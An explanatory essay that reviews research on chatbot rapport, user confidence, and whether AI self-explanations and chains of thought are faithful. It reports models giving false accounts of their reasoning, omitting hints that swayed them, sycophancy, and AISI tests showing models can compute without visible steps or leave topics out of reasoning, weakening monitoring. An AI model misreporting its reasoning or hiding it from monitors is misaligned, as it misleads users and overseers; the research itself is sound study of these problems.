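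Participants also rated their confidence that they could get a language model to do what they want. The average was 4.70 without a video, 5.15 after the machine video and 5.39 after the tool video. The companion video did not produce a reliable increase. The rise after the machine video is surprising because that video explained how models choose words and gave no advice on using them. Perhaps learning a little about how models work made people feel more capable in general. People also trusted a model's output more after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31).

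The video that most encouraged people to see a mind in the chatbot did not make them the most confident or the most trusting. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because hearing that a chatbot is like a friend is different from becoming friends with one, and because the question was about getting results, which involves only functional understanding.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. For each of eight difficult factual questions, participants read a reply from a fictitious model called Theta and then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's replies were wrong. Half also contained a contradiction, such as that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is completely banned.

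The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it had no detectable effect on how much they relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups differed by only two percentage points. They agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, but this difference was not statistically significant. They were better at noticing contradictions than wrong answers, and agreed with 62% of the contradictory replies and 85% of the consistent ones.

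The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the contradictory replies, compared with about 64% in the other groups, a figure implied by the published averages. But viewers of the machine video still agreed with 87% of the consistent replies, half of which were wrong, so thinking of the model as a machine gave them no obvious protection against replies that were consistent but wrong.

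Experience with Theta somewhat weakened the effect of the companion video. Viewers who answered the factual questions first rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 among those who had not yet seen Theta's replies. Their ratings for emotional capacities did not fall detectably. This suggests that users may think a chatbot is less intelligent when it makes mistakes but still see it as caring. But Theta made far more obvious mistakes than a current assistant does, so ordinary use would probably correct people's impressions more slowly.

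### In defence of anthropomorphism

Treating a chatbot as a person may be a sensible way to predict what it will do. Dennett's intentional stance, in the passage that Waytz quotes, starts with treating the thing as a rational agent. The next steps are to work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want. The last is to predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

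Anthropomorphism is most justified when a mechanism is too complicated to follow. Waytz mentions anthropologists who think it helped early humans make sense of complex tools, and computer scientists who recommend it to help people work with intelligent systems. Even guessing what others think by imagining what you would think can be accurate. Language models are extremely opaque tools, and the approach is unusually promising for them because they are trained largely to imitate text that people wrote.

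Suppose the woman tells her assistant in the morning that her dog has died. In the evening, in the same conversation, she asks for a quick dinner recipe. She reasons that the assistant "knows" about the dog and "wants" to be kind and useful, so she predicts that it will say something sympathetic, suggest an easy dish and avoid jokes. She will very likely be right, because people usually respond to bad news this way in the text the model learned from, and later training rewarded considerate replies.

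The physical stance would not help her predict the assistant's words. Even if she knew everything in the machine video, she would have to carry out the network's calculations herself to know which words to expect. On this view, a person who says "it wants to be nice to me" understands her assistant better, for practical purposes, than someone who says only that it predicts the next word.

But the intentional stance brings expectations. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* points out that people who attribute goals and intentions to a robot assume it is rational, predictable and consistent. Some of the most useful predictions about people depend on their knowledge and character staying much the same from one minute to the next.

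The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues shows how this reasoning can fail. A participant might ask the chatbot how cells divide and get a clear, friendly explanation. Following Dennett's steps, she concludes that it knows biology and wants to help her learn, so she predicts an equally good answer to her next question, about how cells produce energy. That would be a good prediction if a human tutor had given the first answer. But the software then switches to the instructions for low warmth and low competence, and the next reply is cold and unhelpful. She might conclude that she has annoyed the chatbot, or that it knows about cell division but not about energy. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the same network produced both replies and only the hidden instructions changed.

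A defender of the intentional stance can reply that the user attributed the wrong beliefs and desires to the chatbot. She should have thought of it as an actor who plays whatever part a director assigns. Then a sudden change of manner wouldn't have surprised her, and she wouldn't have taken a poor answer as proof of ignorance. This probably describes chatbots better than the picture of a tutor does. But she would have to know that chatbots have a director, and she can't learn that fact about how they work by treating one as a friend. Since most users never see the director's instructions, even someone who thinks of her assistant as an actor can't tell when it will get a new part.

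## Do a chatbot's accounts of its own reasoning show how it works?

Users can't see a chatbot's hidden instructions, but they can ask it why it said something. People ask friends this all the time, and the answer often helps them predict what the friend will do next. A chatbot will also answer, in as much detail as the user wants.

Friends can also be wrong about their own reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, describes experiments from 1977 in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Still, a listener can often tell when a friend's reason sounds wrong, because she has human motives herself. She can't judge a chatbot's account in the same way, because she has no experience of being a language model.

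Suppose the woman who talks to her assistant every day asks whether she can leave her flat before the lease ends, and it replies that she can. If she asks why, the network will write a self-explanation after it has already answered. She may also be able to open a panel that shows the reasoning the network wrote before answering, which could have influenced the answer. Researchers with access to the network can also measure its internal activity while it produces the answer, but she can't get those measurements by chatting.

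### How to test an explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. An explanation can be plausible, and even describe a good way to reach the answer, without being faithful.

Researchers can't check every cause of a chatbot's answer, so they test whether it reports a cause they have added themselves. They add something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a remark that an authority favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its explanation mentions the remark. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces this method to earlier work. If the remark changes the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the explanation mentions it in 10 of those 40 cases, the model has acknowledged the remark 25% of the time. Some of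 the 40 answers might have changed anyway, because the network picks its words partly at random, so the test must also measure how often answers change without the remark. Even a model that always mentioned the added remarks could leave out other causes.

Another test applies to reasoning that comes before the answer. Researchers cut the reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake, and then let the model continue. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. (The model may instead have noticed the mistake and silently corrected it, so this test isn't perfect either.)

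### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a self-explanation with measurements of internal activity. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the correct answer to 36 + 59 without writing any steps. Inside the network, the researchers found computations running side by side:

1. One path estimated the size of the sum and put it near 92.
2. Another path dealt only with the last digits. A 6 and a 9 give a sum that ends in 5, which the network had memorized, as many people have.
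3. The network combined these results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, and it works, so a user who checked it would also get 95 and would have no reason to doubt that Claude had used it. The account is partly right, since the network did combine the last digits, but the network made a rough estimate instead of carrying a 1.

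Anthropic suggests this happens because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums without writing them out. If that is right, the same could happen with other skills. For example, an assistant asked how it softened a harsh email may well describe what a human editor would do.

One sum by one older model doesn't show how often chatbots' explanations of their own reasoning are wrong. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it found may come from the tools rather than the model. Researchers needed several hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

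Some self-explanations are much further from the truth. In *Speaking to No One*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) quote a conversation in which a user asked a chatbot for a SHA-256 hash, a long string of characters calculated from a piece of data. The chatbot gave a wrong one and, when asked why, blamed a copying error or a mix-up with another hash in its "cache". When the user asked what cache it meant, it said instead that it had chosen a "fast mode" over a "computational mode" because it was lazy and overconfident.

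Brosnahan and Lipińska call this account false. It was probably right that the chatbot had made up a convincing-looking string instead of calculating one, but the user had no way to tell that part from the rest. The confession of laziness also makes the chatbot seem like a person.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Written reasoning is more likely to be faithful, because the answer can depend on it. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and they could see the network computing the square root of 64 as part of the process. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, and they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that led there.

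Models trained to reason at length acknowledge hints more often than other models, but they still often fail to mention them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which such models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), also citing work from 2025, gives a figure below 20%.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword search that found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A user who never opens the reasoning panel would miss most of these acknowledgements. Even the higher figure may overstate how often the reasoning texts admit that the hint had an influence, because a keyword search can't reliably distinguish such an admission from a mere mention of the hint.

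*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The researchers removed the parts where the model attributed its answer to something, then compared the rest of the reasoning. The reasoning behind opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind matching answers. GPT-4o was the exception, since its reasoning changed with its answer. If nearly the same argument can lead to "yes" on one occasion and "no" on another, reading it won't help a user predict the answer.

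Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model needed it to perform well, and other research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A model has to use the text for a calculation that is too long to do internally. It probably doesn't need the text to judge whether an email sounds rude, so the reasoning it shows may have had little effect on that judgment. Most of what the woman asks her assistant is more like the email question.

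Newer models can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested which mathematics problems models could solve with no written steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could only solve those that take students about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, so it will probably keep growing.

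Models may also be gaining control over what their reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this lack of control as reassuring, because a model that can't edit its reasoning will have difficulty hiding anything there. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out a topic when told to, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

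These tests measured what models can do when researchers ask them to, so they don't show that assistants often hide steps in ordinary use. Reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint position paper, argued for doing so and called the opportunity promising but fragile. Users should still expect the text to be incomplete, especially if the app displays only a summary.

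### Can a language model observe itself?

The sum shows that a model can lack insight into one of its skills, but it might still have some insight into others. Anthropic's researchers tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by injecting concepts into a network. They added the pattern of internal activity that represents a known concept to the network's activity and measured how this affected the model's reports about its own state. Since the researchers had chosen the concept, they knew what an accurate report would contain. In some situations, models noticed the injected concept and named it correctly.

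Other evidence for self-knowledge comes from studies listed in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), in which models could predict which questions they were likely to answer correctly or describe habits they had picked up in training. Researchers can also train this ability. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), they disturbed the internal activity of small models and taught them to report which sentence the disturbance affected.

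*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that researchers have been too quick to call such results introspection. A correct report doesn't show that the model consulted its internal state if an outsider could work out the same report from the question alone. In one of the tests the paper re-examines, simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. In another, models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal activity from tampering with their input text. They may have detected something unusual without identifying it as internal.

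*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly answers these objections. Researchers altered a model's internal activity while keeping the visible text the same, so the text could not have revealed the change, and found that the alteration influenced the model's reports. But other tests suggest that models lack such insight into themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgments matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed.

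Even the favourable results are of limited use to someone who asks a chatbot, "Why did you say that?" Noticing an injected concept is much simpler than tracing why it gave particular advice about a lease. A user also can't tell from conversation alone whether a report is based on internal activity or invented, which is why Anthropic's researchers had to inject concepts.

The woman might do better to ask the assistant which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines one form of introspection as having accurate beliefs about one's own behaviour that are useful for making decisions. An assistant that could forecast its errors accurately would improve her predictive understanding, even if it couldn't say how it produced its answers. She could also compare its forecasts with what happened, which she can't do with its stories about a "fast mode".

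### What explanations do to people

People can become more confident even when an explanation is calculated from a model's behaviour rather than written by a chatbot. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, demonstrated this early on with a program that predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with its predicted risk. Coloured cells showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction:

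predicted risk = 32% + the sum of the contributions of the borrower's facts.

The 32% was the share of borrowers in the data who had missed a payment. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points. The facts interacted, so the same fact could count for more, less or nothing with another borrower, rather than adding a fixed score.

Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 online. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their understanding of the program from 1 to 7 at several points and answered eight questions about what it would predict for new borrowers.

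| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After using the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the program decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right with a moderator and 2.66 online, while guessing would have produced 1.86. They had learned something, but less than they thought. Answering the questions did not make either group less confident. Writing an explanation did not make the online group less confident either, though they spent less time on it than the moderated group (6.7 minutes against 10.9). Online ratings fell sharply only when people saw which of their answers were wrong. Chatbot users don't get that kind of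 feedback if they never check the chatbot's answers.

The experiment doesn't show that the explanations made anyone worse at predicting the program, because nobody took the test before seeing them. The online group's ratings may have risen partly because people had spent more time with the data.

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) showed 160 people pictures, questions about them, and the answers of several AI systems built for this task. Half the participants also saw explanations the systems had written, and the other half served as a comparison group. Everyone saw the pictures in colour, but the systems received some of them in shades of grey. The researchers used only pictures for which losing the colour turned a right answer into a wrong one. Asked about the season in one grey picture, a system answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass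 is dry", although its input contained no green.

The researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice that the systems could not see colour, but people who saw explanations rated the systems higher on everything. For the grey pictures, the average rating for recognizing colours was about 2.2 out of 5 with explanations and 1.7 without. For recognizing shapes, it was 2.8 with explanations and 2.2 without. The higher rating for shapes may have been fair, since shapes were still visible in grey, but the one for colours was a mistake. All these ratings were low because people could see from the picture that the answer was wrong, whereas the woman can't check an answer about her lease at a glance.

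In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 Americans tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Two groups saw a panel showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before it gave its advice. One group read that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and non-judgmental, and the other read that it aimed to rely on expert knowledge. A third group saw no thinking.

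| Average rating | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (0 to 100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| "Understanding and trust" (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with showing no thinking, the emotional version significantly raised ratings of empathy and warmth, and the expert version raised ratings of "understanding and trust". Ratings of competence did not differ significantly. The name "understanding and trust" is misleading because the questions were about whether the chatbot had understood the user and whether the user trusted it. The experiment therefore shows that visible thinking can increase something close to rapport, but not that it makes people feel they understand the chatbot.

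The thinking in this experiment was unfaithful by design. The researchers had a language model write it from instructions to describe the chatbot's values, while the instructions for the advice were the same in all three groups. Yet one participant felt that the chatbot "was deliberating my circumstances", and another was glad to see its "thought process". Some of the benefit may have come from the five-second pause, which the group without thinking didn't have. But the pause can't explain why the emotional version seemed more emotionally responsive than the expert one (49 against 39 out of 100). Other participants found the display fake or patronizing.

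Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested whether people notice when the reasoning is bad. Each of the 68 participants saw six answers to factual questions, three with correct reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning placed Miami in California but still concluded, correctly, that it is not on the West Coast. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

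People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning, so the flaws made some of them more careful. But the added sentence about certainty mattered at least as much. People accepted 96% of answers when it expressed certainty, 91% when there was no added sentence, and 84% when it expressed doubt. The sentence was not based on how reliable the answer was, so a user who judges an answer by how sure the reasoning sounds can be misled by wording alone. Since everyone had access to some reasoning, the experiment can't show whether people would have judged the answers better without it.

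### Can an unfaithful explanation be useful?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that what a chatbot writes when asked to explain itself is not an explanation. The software responds to the request by running the network again to predict more text. To describe how it produced the first answer, the network would need information about that process, such as which weights and internal activity were involved, and Sarkar maintains that it has no access to this information. The same is true when a user asks for the answer and the explanation in one message. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

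Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. The example shows the danger of asking a source to confirm its own claims, but it illustrates the argument poorly because the lawyers needed to know whether the cases existed, not how ChatGPT had produced them. They could have found out by searching the databases.

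The argument fits the sum and the hash well, but the claim that a model has no access to its earlier processing now looks too strong. In the concept-injection experiments, models showed some ability to recall earlier internal states and distinguish them from the text they had read. The argument is also weaker for reasoning that comes before an answer. If the network needs the written steps to solve a problem, those steps are part of the process.

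A chatbot's account of its reasoning can also help users find errors without being faithful. Sarkar accepts this and gives the example of an AI system that writes spreadsheet formulas, where the user needs to know what the formula does, not how the network came up with it. Participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment described using reasoning in a similar way. One liked being able to "see where the bad information was coming from", and another wanted separate steps to find where an answer had gone wrong. The experiment didn't measure how many errors participants found.

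Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself should reply that "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour", and then offer arguments for and against its answer. The arguments are more useful than the disclaimer because checking them can help the user find a mistake.

So the woman could ask her assistant which clause of the lease allows her to leave her flat early, instead of asking why it said she could. If the clause doesn't say what the assistant claims, she has found an error, whatever went on inside the network. But this works only for the steps the assistant writes down. If it overlooked another clause that requires six months' notice, she could check every step and find nothing wrong.

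## Has anyone shown that rapport inflates confidence in understanding a chatbot?

No one appears to have shown this. To do so, researchers would have to make some participants feel closer to a chatbot than other participants do, ask all of them how well they think they understand it, and test whether they are right. Published experiments include one or two of these steps, but none seems to include all three.

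### Experiments that vary warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came close to showing this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and randomly assigned them to one of five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences of their own, and showed an interest in the user. The researchers created these versions by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, so users could not easily talk the chatbot out of its manner. Another 1,506 people had only one session.

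People who used a friendly version of the chatbot scored about 10 points higher on "perceived understanding" than people who used a cold one, on a scale from 0 to 100. This was a measure of rapport, because the researchers asked people whether the AI understood them. They did not ask whether people understood the AI, or have them predict its answers. They did ask how sure people were of their opinions on whether AI is conscious, but nobody can check whether those opinions are correct.

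The results are still useful for testing the hypothesis. Friendliness created rapport, though a moderately friendly version created more than the friendliest one. Users' sense of being understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with the friendly versions. A woman who has talked to her assistant for eight months may therefore feel less understood than she did in the first week. Giving the chatbot notes on earlier conversations changed most ratings very little. Even without notes, the friendly versions gave users a stronger impression that the chatbot remembered them.

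Friendliness also changed the content of the replies. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the model scored 37% at the coldest setting and 89% at the friendliest, though both settings were somewhat more extreme than those in the four-week study. A chatbot that nearly always agrees may be easier to predict, which could give its users good reason to be more confident. An experiment on rapport needs to rule out this explanation for any increase in confidence.

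Other experiments on warmth measured different outcomes. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied a chatbot's design and sociability, and measured anthropomorphism, engagement and trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examined trust and reliance. Kadambi and colleagues collected ratings of closeness, trust, usefulness and other measures, but not of how well people understood the chatbot.

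### Experiments that test predictions

Some researchers have tested how well people can predict a language model, but without varying rapport. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. If the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, for example, the second might be whether it could outrun a sports car. The volunteers also rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

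With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each accuracy figure is based on 700 predictions, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. When the second question changed an assumption behind the first, people were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

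This is the best available evidence that seeing a chatbot's own words can raise people's confidence in predicting it much more than their accuracy. However, the explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may have contributed to the rise in confidence, and ratings on a 5-point scale can't measure how overconfident people were. Still, the volunteers had no relationship with GPT-4, which the instructions called a "robot", so confidence can apparently rise more than accuracy even without rapport.

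People can also misjudge a chatbot they have designed themselves. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked people to write instructions for a chatbot that offers emotional support. The researchers compared the traits people expected the chatbot to have with measurements of the network's internal activity as it processed the instructions. People misjudged 11 of 15 traits by this standard, which is imperfect because the chatbot might behave differently in conversation. Showing users the measurements increased their trust in the chatbot.

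*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) suggests where such mistakes come from. Participants predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to the choices people make than to those GPT-4o made. If rapport leads users to see a chatbot as a person, users who feel rapport with it should make predictions even closer to human choices than other users do. The experiment did not test this.

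### Does conversation create false confidence?

A conversation might produce false confidence even if the chatbot isn't especially friendly. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have examined this with assistants that answer questions about another AI system, such as one that assesses loan applications.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications. For each one, participants made a decision, saw an AI system's advice, and could then change their minds. The system was right about seven of the ten. One group received no explanations of the advice, and another could look them up on a dashboard. Two groups got the same explanations from simple chatbots that they controlled mostly with buttons. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4.

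Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I can understand why the system provided specific explanations." According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding, but these ratings did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two simple chatbots. People with a dashboard or a simple chatbot found the system more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the dashboard and the chatbots did not differ significantly on this measure either.

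The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard and simple chatbot groups on the test of understanding. When their first decision was right and the system's advice was wrong, they also kept their own decision only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the dashboard group and 57% for people without explanations. He and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth may be responsible, and that a more fluent conversation may strengthen it.

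That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. To test understanding, the researchers asked people which three facts about the applicant had most influenced their own decision, then compared these with the facts that most influenced the system. Someone who understood the system perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so its members may have differed from the others. And with about 61 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least half a standard deviation.

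*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with a better test. The researchers trained a program to predict bicycle rentals from too little data, so that it made recognizable mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Forty-two people studied graphs of how each factor affected the program's predictions. About half could ask a chatbot for help, and the others had a fixed list of questions and answers. Everyone then answered questions about the program without help.

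On average, people correctly answered 48% of the questions about how the program worked (guessing would have given 20%) and 33% of those about where it went wrong (17% by guessing). The two groups' scores did not differ. But with about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed even a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, and people made only modest use of the help. The published results don't include how well people thought they understood the program.

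*Conversational Explanations* (2025) reports that discussing an AI system's explanations with an assistant can also improve people's understanding of them. It tested understanding before and after people either discussed the explanations or read about them. The evidence on conversation is therefore mixed, and none of these assistants was designed to build rapport.

### The same text, with and without a chatbot

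The clearest evidence that a chatbot can inflate people's confidence is about the topics it explains. The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment in which 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Before predicting, one group asked a custom version of ChatGPT for explanations, which the researchers had fixed in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. All the students then wrote their own explanations and rated them.

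The gap between students' predictions and their later ratings was largest in the group that used the chatbot. These students also wrote less accurate explanations than those who read the texts directly, according to human coders and an automatic comparison of the texts. Both groups had the same information, so something about getting it from a chatbot must have made the difference.

It's less clear what that was. The students may have become more confident because asking questions and getting answers felt like learning. They may also have read the texts less carefully because they expected to be able to ask again. In that case, their predictions need not have been higher than those of the students who read the texts directly, but they would have learned less and noticed this when they tried to write. The groups were small, with about 34 students each if the researchers divided them equally.

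The experiment concerned the students' understanding of the topics, not of ChatGPT. People might overestimate both for the same reason, but finding out would require measuring both. The experiment also did not vary rapport, since no group had a friendlier chatbot than another. A test of rapport should still keep the information the same, as the researchers did here, which is the experiment's best feature.

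### Other explanations for a link

If a survey found that people who feel close to a chatbot are also overconfident about it, rapport would be only one possible explanation.

Fluency is another possible explanation. Friendly replies are often easier to read than curt ones, and people can mistake this ease for understanding. If so, a neutral chatbot that wrote equally smooth prose would make its users just as confident. The loan experiment gives this idea little support. The GPT-4 assistant could talk much more freely than the button-driven chatbots, but its users rated the system as slightly less understandable and predictable, a difference that was not statistically significant.

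Perceived competence is harder to separate from rapport. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research in which users who thought a chatbot was personalized also thought it was warm and competent. A user who believes her assistant is nearly always right will confidently predict that its next answer will be right, but her confidence reflects her opinion of the assistant, not of her own understanding. If the assistant is right as often as she believes, her confidence will be well calibrated even if she doesn't know where it fails.

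People may also become overconfident from using a chatbot a lot. In Beretta and Rinzivillo's invented example, the user who "knows how it thinks" has used an assistant for weeks, but nothing suggests that this person likes it. The example therefore illustrates overconfidence from familiarity at least as well as overconfidence from rapport. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They were particularly slow to learn each agent's strengths and weaknesses. Among the dating couples that Swann and Gill studied, involvement predicted confidence better than the length of the relationship did, but nobody seems to have made that comparison for chatbots.

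Finally, confidence might cause rapport. People who feel they can predict a chatbot may find it relaxing to use and grow fond of it. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of users that they had predicted the chatbot unusually well, then measuring how close all the users felt to it. If the praised users felt closer, at least part of any link found in surveys would come from confidence increasing rapport.

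### An experiment that could settle the question

A good experiment would randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral assistant, and to one session or four weeks of regular use. This gives four groups. It could work as follows:

1. The same model writes the content of every reply. A second program rewrites it in a warm or neutral tone without changing the facts, the advice, the length or how certain the reply sounds. Independent readers check that both versions seem equally competent and equally easy to read.
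2. Participants work through a fixed list of tasks, so that people with the warm assistant see the same successes and mistakes as people with the neutral one.
3. They rate how close they feel to the assistant. They also rate separately how well they can use it, how well they can predict it and how well they know how it works.
4. They see 40 pairs of new questions. The assistant has answered one question in each pair correctly and the other incorrectly. Participants pick the one it got wrong and state their confidence, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%.

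The pairs control for perceived competence because each contains exactly one mistake, so thinking highly of the assistant doesn't help anyone choose. The assistant's answers can vary, so the researchers should use only questions it almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

The main result is each person's overconfidence, which is their average confidence minus the share of pairs they judged correctly. Chance has a large effect on scores in short tests, even one with 40 pairs. If a person has a 60% chance of being right about each pair, their score on 40 pairs will typically vary by about 8 percentage points from one test to another. With 10 pairs, it would vary by about 15.

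The smaller the effect the researchers want to detect, the more participants they need. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is a reasonable target. If overconfidence has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, users of the warm assistant would be 4.5 points more overconfident than users of the neutral one at that effect size.

With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. By the usual 5% criterion, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the study would find a significant result only about half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below the threshold as often as above it. To succeed 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or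 2.80 in total. So

0.3 = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × (2.80/0.3)² ≈ 174.2.

The researchers therefore need about 175 people per group, or 700 for all four. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, about 91% of those who started the four weeks stayed to the end, so each four-week group would have to start with about 192 people for 175 to finish.

Testing whether the effect of warmth grows over four weeks takes more people, because researchers must subtract one difference between groups from another, and both contain random error. To detect a change of 0.3 standard deviations in the effect of warmth, they would need about 349 people in each of four groups, or nearly 1,400 in total. This is expensive but feasible. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people for each level of warmth in their four-week study and about 300 in their one-session study. They could have answered most of the question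 by adding a forecasting test.

The results could support the hypothesis or count against it:

| Warm assistant compared with neutral | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Users feel closer and are more confident, but no more accurate | The hypothesis is probably right |
| Users feel closer, and confidence and accuracy rise equally | Rapport helps people learn and does not create false confidence |
| Users feel closer but are no more confident | Rapport does not inflate confidence |
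| Overconfidence is the same, but higher after four weeks than after one session | Long use is responsible, not rapport |
| Users feel no closer | The experiment failed to create rapport and can't test the hypothesis |

To reject the hypothesis, the researchers would have to show that any effect is too small to matter, not just that the difference isn't statistically significant. With 175 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.21 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference. If users of the warm assistant were only 0.05 standard deviations more overconfident, the interval would run from −0.16 to 0.26, which excludes an effect of 0.3.

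Even with the first result in the table, warm wording might have raised confidence directly, without any rapport, because the experimenters control the assistant's tone but not people's feelings. They could check this by switching half of the warm four-week group to the neutral tone just before the forecasts, which would require a larger group. If these users remained as overconfident as those who kept the warm tone, the cause would more likely be the relationship built over four weeks than the assistant's wording during the forecasts.

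## Do rapport and misplaced confidence make people check less?

False confidence matters most when it stops someone from checking. The last step of the rapport hypothesis is that people check less. Psychologists were studying this long before chatbots, because pilots and plant operators also accept a machine's output without checking it.

### Automation bias before chatbots

In the late twentieth century, computers took over much of the work of flying airliners and running power stations and chemical plants. Pilots and operators increasingly watched the computers instead of controlling the equipment themselves. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the computer raised no alarm. In an error of commission, someone follows the computer's recommendation even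 though other evidence shows it is wrong.

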